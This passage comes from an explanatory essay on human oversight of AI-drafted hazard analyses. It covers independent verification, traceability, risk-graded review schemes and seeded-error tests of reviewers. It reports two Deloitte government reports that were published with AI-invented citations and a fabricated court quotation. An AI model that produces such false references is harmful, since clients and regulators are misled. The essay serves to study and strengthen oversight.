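| Correction | Lead engineer | Replaces 20 wrong rows and adds 10 missing ones | 6 |
| Independent verification | Second engineer | Works out the most serious scenarios from the drawings, then compares them with the worksheet | 8 |
| Signature | Lead engineer | Settles the open questions and signs | 2 |

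The lead engineer should be someone who could do the whole HAZOP without AI. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's licensing board advises engineers not to use AI on projects outside their established competence and expects them to be able to reproduce its output independently. An LLM may not repeat its own wording, so this is best read as requiring that the lead engineer could reach the same conclusions from the drawings. PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, also expects her to study the tool's documentation and test the tool on problems with known answers (*Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work*, 2026).

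PEGNL requires records of the tool and its version, what the AI contributed, the sources and the steps taken to validate the result. The North Carolina board also wants the inputs and outputs. For the tank, the depot would keep the exact prompt, the revision number of each drawing and the untouched first draft. Comparing that draft with the signed version shows what the engineer changed. The software can also record how long she spent on the review. If she approved 200 rows in an hour, she averaged 18 seconds on each, barely enough time to open a drawing.

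Each statement also needs a record of where it came from and whether it has been verified. In *AI as Consumer and Participant*, Ji asked Claude about a sample engineering model that requires a car to stop from 100 kilometres an hour within 10 metres on a poor road. Claude calculated that this would take a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can achieve on any surface. But the model didn't record where the 10 metres came from, or whether it was a verified figure or a placeholder. Ji would record both, as well as whether an AI or a person wrote each statement. In the HAZOP, "the trip stops the pump within five seconds" might carry the note "design target from the supplier's data sheet, not yet tested on site".

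Both engineers can reject a row or the whole draft, and the manager who needs the document by Friday can't overrule them. If the two engineers disagree, they write down their reasons and a third engineer decides. Stein also recommends recording when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, so that disagreement becomes a normal part of the work.

### When the supplier updates the model

A new version of the model doesn't affect an analysis that engineers have already signed. If the update arrives halfway through a study, the depot should finish with the old version or treat the new output as a separate draft. It should repeat its tests before the next study. If somebody later discovers that one version often mistook level gauges for pressure gauges, the depot can use its version records to find every analysis that relied on that version.

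Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a rule for adjusting oversight of AI agents that write software for banks. Oversight increases immediately after an anomaly, a security incident or a change in regulations. It decreases only after at least 20 consecutive releases without problems, and only if reviewers rejected fewer than 5 per cent and the compliance department agrees.

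Making oversight harder to relax than to tighten is sensible, but these thresholds are too weak for safety work. By the 3/n rule, 20 results without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent. A low rejection rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers who approve everything without reading it will meet the target.

### Five controls and the failures they address

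Stein recommends five controls for AI-assisted safety review, each aimed at a different way in which reliance on AI can weaken people's judgement:

| Control | Failure it addresses | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification of the most important findings | Reviewers start from the AI's answer and follow its errors | The second engineer assesses an overflow before she reads the worksheet |
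| Stated uncertainty and limits | Reviewers trust a figure that looks more certain than it is | The draft gives the assumptions behind "SIL 2" |
| Traceability | Reviewers accept statements that they can't easily check | Each row links to a drawing and its revision number |
| Practice without AI | Staff lose the skills they need to notice AI errors | The team does one HAZOP a year entirely by hand |
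| Named accountability, with monitoring | Everyone assumes that somebody else has checked, or checks less over time | One engineer answers for each judgement, and the company tracks how many errors she finds |

Independent verification takes the most resources of these, and Stein would reserve it for findings that could change the outcome of a safety case. The depot must decide which findings those are. If it relies on the AI's severity ratings, an overflow that the AI rated as a minor spill will go unchecked. The second engineer should therefore also choose findings from the lead engineer's first list and add a few rows at random. Before reading the worksheet, she should write down the possible causes of an overflow herself, because the AI's findings won't include any hazards it missed.

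Stating uncertainty is most useful near a threshold. The trip needs SIL 2 if the gauge sticks once in ten years, but SIL 3 if it sticks more often than once in five years. A draft that gives only "SIL 2" doesn't show how much the rating depends on the gauge's failure rate. If the draft states the rate it assumes, an engineer can check it against the maintenance log.

Evidence from aviation gives some support for having staff practise without AI. According to Stein, exposing pilots to deliberate automation failures during training reduces automation bias more than only warning them, although it doesn't eliminate the bias. The depot would also have to maintain its older analysis tools and procedures so that staff could practise with them.

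Stein suggests tracking how often reviewers accept or change the AI's recommendations, how thoroughly they verify them and how many deliberately inserted errors they find. The rate of changes is hard to interpret alone. If engineers changed 15 per cent of recommendations last year and 5 per cent this year, they may have become careless or the model may have improved. The company can distinguish the two by checking what share of the inserted errors engineers found, because it knows how many there were.

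Stein also points out that the NRC's guidance on human factors covers people and automation at the plants it regulates, but not the agency's own reviews. The guidance requires an operator to justify what it automates and show that people can take over when the automation fails. He wants the NRC to apply the same standard to its own use of AI. That is reasonable, though he doesn't report a trial of the five controls together.

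### Grading oversight by risk

No company can independently verify everything, so most schemes match the checks to the risk. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels for the federation Engineers Europe. Kang also uses three. *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (Brown, 2026) describes two, mainly for systems in operation such as driverless cars.

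| Scheme | Lightest oversight | Heaviest oversight | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortis and colleagues | Basic review, for formatting and non-critical summaries | Formal verification and validation, traceability and independent review, for safety-critical work and formal sign-off | None |
| Kang | Automatic tests and monitoring, for internal software | A person approves both the approach and the release, for functions such as loan approval | A calculation with assumed inputs |
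| Brown | The AI acts while a person watches and can intervene | The AI can't act without a person's input | Examples, without measurements |

Brown's distinction doesn't help much with a HAZOP, because a draft has no effect until somebody approves it. The levels in Cortis and colleagues' note fit better, but the middle one could mislead. It covers "supporting preliminary analysis", which a competent engineer has to review and compare with known data. Someone could place a preliminary hazard list at that level because of its name, even though designers may use the list to decide whether the trip gets its own sensor. The depot should grade a document by how people will use it, and the note places anything that influences design decisions in the highest level.

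Kang's scheme is the most exact, since a program assigns the level by fixed rules. Kang argues briefly that more risk never leads to less oversight and that doubtful cases get more, but the printed rules don't ensure this. They assign all customer-facing software to the middle level before testing whether the classification is uncertain. An internal program with an uncertain classification therefore gets the strictest oversight, while an equally uncertain customer-facing program gets less. Testing for uncertainty first would easily correct this. A second person should check the grading rules themselves, because a single mistake like this weakens the oversight of many documents.

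### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers work is to plant known mistakes, or seeded errors, in their material, as Drapeau proposes, and count how many they find. A reviewer who finds 45 of 60 seeded errors has a detection rate of 75 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 84 per cent, so 60 errors give only a rough estimate.

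Suppose she then reviews 1,000 statements that contain 30 real errors. If she catches 75 per cent of them, she misses seven or eight, though the interval puts the number between about five and eleven. If a second reader has the same detection rate and misses errors independently of her, about two remain. But if the second reader catches just 30 per cent of the errors she missed, about five remain.

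The company can find out whether its two readers miss the same errors by giving both the same copy seeded with errors. Suppose the first reader missed 15. If the second finds 11 of those, the two are working almost independently. If he finds four or five, they have similar blind spots, and the company would gain more by changing the second reader's method, for example by having him start from the drawings instead of the draft, than by adding a third reader.

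Seeded errors also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If the first reader finds 24 real errors in a long document and catches 75 per cent of the seeded ones, the document probably had about 32 real errors, of which eight remain. This assumes that real and seeded errors are equally hard to find.

That assumption is doubtful. People tend to plant errors that are easy to describe, such as a changed number that contradicts the drawing. An LLM's own mistakes are often consistent with the rest of the text and may appear in several rows. The depot can make the test more realistic by reusing mistakes from earlier AI drafts, but somebody has already found those mistakes. The depot should therefore treat 75 per cent as a probable overestimate. For comparison, the developers in Tufano and colleagues' code review experiment found half of the planted faults. At that rate, reviewers would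 miss 15 of the 30 errors.

The number of seeded errors affects the result too. If 60 of 200 rows are wrong, the reviewer soon notices and becomes more suspicious than she would be in normal work. Planting five errors in each of 12 worksheets gives the same total but is less obvious. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests but not which worksheets contain the errors.

The quality engineer must also make sure that no planted error reaches the signed document. He should plant them only in a copy, keep a list that the reviewers can't open, and have a program compare the final worksheet with that list before anyone signs.

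### Seeding a missing hazard

The quality engineer tests whether reviewers notice missing hazards by deleting known ones. He takes a finished HAZOP that the company trusts, removes the row about the sensor that the gauge and the trip share, and gives the worksheet to a reviewer who has never seen the original. He also has to remove every other trace of the hazard, including the action to install a second sensor and the gap in the row numbers. The reviewer passes if she adds the hazard back in any wording, so somebody who understands the plant has to mark the result.

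The company should report deleted hazards separately from wrong statements. The reviewer who found 45 of 60 errors might have caught 40 of 45 wrong statements but only 5 of 15 deleted hazards. Her overall rate is 75 per cent, but her rate for deleted hazards is 33 per cent, with an interval from about 15 to 58 per cent. Combining the two would hide her weakness at spotting missing hazards, the task that matters most in a HAZOP.

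Deleted hazards are also probably easier to find than those that AI drafts omit on their own, because an earlier team had already thought of each one. The depot can make the test harder by using causes that a team discovered only after an incident or near miss.

Stein proposes blind tests with inserted errors but doesn't say what detection rate would be good enough. The depot can set its own target. If it expects the AI to get 20 rows wrong in a worksheet and can tolerate two, its reviewers have to catch 90 per cent of the errors between them. If they can't, the depot needs a better draft or a different way of checking.

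### What the signature means

In the US and Canada, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal or signature on engineering documents. US licensing boards require that engineer to have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which means direct control and personal supervision. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, adds that engineers don't meet the definition if they only review documents after they have been prepared and took no part in design and development.

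This is a strict condition for AI-assisted work. An engineer who carefully reads a finished AI-written HAZOP and signs it would probably not meet it. In the arrangement for the tank, the lead engineer sets the limits of the study and lists the hazards before the draft exists, so she has a much stronger claim to be in charge.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from NSPE's ethics board, applies the definition to an engineer who used AI to draft a groundwater report and to produce plans for changes at the same site. The engineer checked the report's main facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features that local rules required.

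The board accepted how the engineer checked the report, but objected to the engineer uploading the client's confidential data without permission and leaving out technical citations. It judged the handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had sealed them without maintaining responsible charge. The board was right that AI work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, but an engineer can't tell from this how many errors a thorough review should find.

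The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors also lets engineers use AI as a tool but holds them responsible for whatever they sign and seal. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the ACEC Research Institute, a research body for US engineering firms, reaches the same conclusion. Cortis and colleagues write that European engineers can't delegate this personal responsibility to a tool. PEGNL warns that an engineer can't blame software for a result or use it as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

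The legal force of this guidance varies. PEGNL can discipline engineers who don't follow its guideline. NCEES, the US council of licensing boards, adopted a position statement in 2025 that calls for independent checks of AI output. That statement is not law in Idaho, according to a letter in the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The bodies also disagree about disclosure. PEGNL requires engineers to tell clients when AI materially influences their work, while the NSPE board found no general duty to do so unless the contract requires it.

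Older rules can also apply to careless use of a tool. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Decision of the Discipline Committee* (2025) describes a case, unrelated to AI, in which a British Columbia panel found an engineer guilty of professional misconduct and incompetence. One allegation was that the engineer had relied on an unregistered person to run calculations in software the engineer was not proficient with. Someone who signs an AI-written fault tree without understanding the method could face a similar complaint.

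The British nuclear licence condition on suitably qualified and experienced people (SQEP) makes both the operator and the individual responsible for ensuring that the individual is competent for the particular duty. For an engineer who checks AI drafts, her training record and how well she catches errors planted to test her would be better evidence of competence than her job title or her years of writing HAZOPs.

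More general British guidance leaves the details to the engineer. The Engineering Council updated its ethical principles in February 2026, adding one on responsibility for the future of technology. The five principles listed in the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Ethical principles for the engineering profession* also include accuracy and rigour, but they are too broad to settle how long someone should spend on a row.

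Making someone responsible also achieves little if they can't influence the result. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) call this a responsibility gap, and argue that whoever is accountable needs both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it. In the tank example, a junior engineer who signs because her manager is away has the responsibility without the control. Mao and colleagues propose a method for finding such gaps and writing requirements to close them. Experts rated the resulting requirements higher than those from an ordinary method on six of seven measures, but most participants were students and nobody has tried the method on a real industrial project.

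### Official reports that went out with AI errors

Two government reports from the consulting firm Deloitte show that false AI output can get past both the supplier and the client. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published one of them, a review of a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* notes that it was an "independent assurance review". The review cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Fortune (2025) reports that a university researcher, Chris Rudge, alerted the media, and that the firm agreed to refund part of its $290,000 fee. In the corrected version, Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI, according to a later article in Fortune (2025).

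The second report, a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, cost the province 1.6 million Canadian dollars. It also cited research papers that don't exist, as The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed. Deloitte reissued it with corrected citations, and the province now requires bidders to disclose how they intend to use AI, according to Scroll.in. Finding out who was at fault has been harder. A watchdog said it couldn't investigate Deloitte's use of AI (Brake, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, August 2026).

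Neither document was a hazard analysis, so the cases don't show how often engineers make such mistakes. But an invented paper is one of the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can search for the title, and both reports were still published with such errors. Outsiders found them because the reports were public. A HAZOP usually stays within the company and the regulator, so a false entry could remain undiscovered for years. The lack of well-known cases is therefore weak evidence that safety documents are free of false entries.

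### Does the checking use up the time saved?

The strongest practical objection to rigorous oversight is that it takes as much time as the AI saves. Kang writes that in software, reviewing everything at the usual speed "entirely" consumes the benefit. He cites research in which experienced developers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI, and in which reviews took 91 per cent longer. Those results concern programmers and may not hold for newer models, but they show that drafting faster with AI doesn't guarantee finishing the project sooner.

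For the tank, the steps in the table add up to 41 hours. Without AI, the same HAZOP would take 50: 40 to write, eight for independent verification and two for the signature. The saving is nine hours, or 18 per cent. It depends on how many rows the lead engineer has to write herself, at 12 minutes each:

| Rows she replaces or adds | Total hours with AI | Compared with 50 hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
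| 10 | 37 | 13 saved |
| 30 | 41 | 9 saved |
| 75 | 50 | No difference |
| 126 | 60 | 10 lost |

The last line corresponds to the HAZOP test by Lee and colleagues, in which 63 per cent of the best model's scenarios were invalid. With a draft that poor, the objection is right and the engineer should write the HAZOP herself. A current model may do much better, but the depot can find out only by counting that model's invalid scenarios.

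The AI draft adds two steps, the row check and the seeding, which together take 20 hours. The seeding is easier to reduce, since the depot doesn't need to test every worksheet once it has a reasonable estimate of each reviewer's detection rate. Cutting the row check from five minutes to two would save ten hours, but the depot should first measure how many more errors reviewers would miss.

Kang's answer to the objection is to grade the oversight. He calculates that his scheme keeps 84 to 97 per cent of the speed of AI coding without such controls, with a central estimate of 91 per cent. This is a weighted average of assumed speeds, and it depends heavily on how much of the work is low-risk:

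0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% = 91%

The 10 per cent in the last term is the share of work that needs the strictest oversight. A safety department might have the opposite mix, with 60 per cent of its work at the strictest level, 25 in the middle and 15 at the lightest. Kang's speeds then give an overall speed of 69 per cent. He also cites gains of 20 to 56 per cent from AI on well-defined coding tasks. If those gains mean that much more output per hour, the department would produce between 17 per cent less and 8 per cent more than without AI. Grading therefore helps a company with plenty of routine work much more than a team that mostly writes hazard analyses.

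Such a team might still want the AI draft for the hazards it adds. The depot can count these by comparing the draft with the lead engineer's first list and asking the second engineer which additions are real. This count will overstate the AI's contribution, because the lead engineer's four-hour list is shorter than a full analysis. But if a dozen drafts have added no real cause that the engineers had overlooked, and checking them has taken as long as the drafts saved, the depot has no reason to keep using the tool for HAZOPs.
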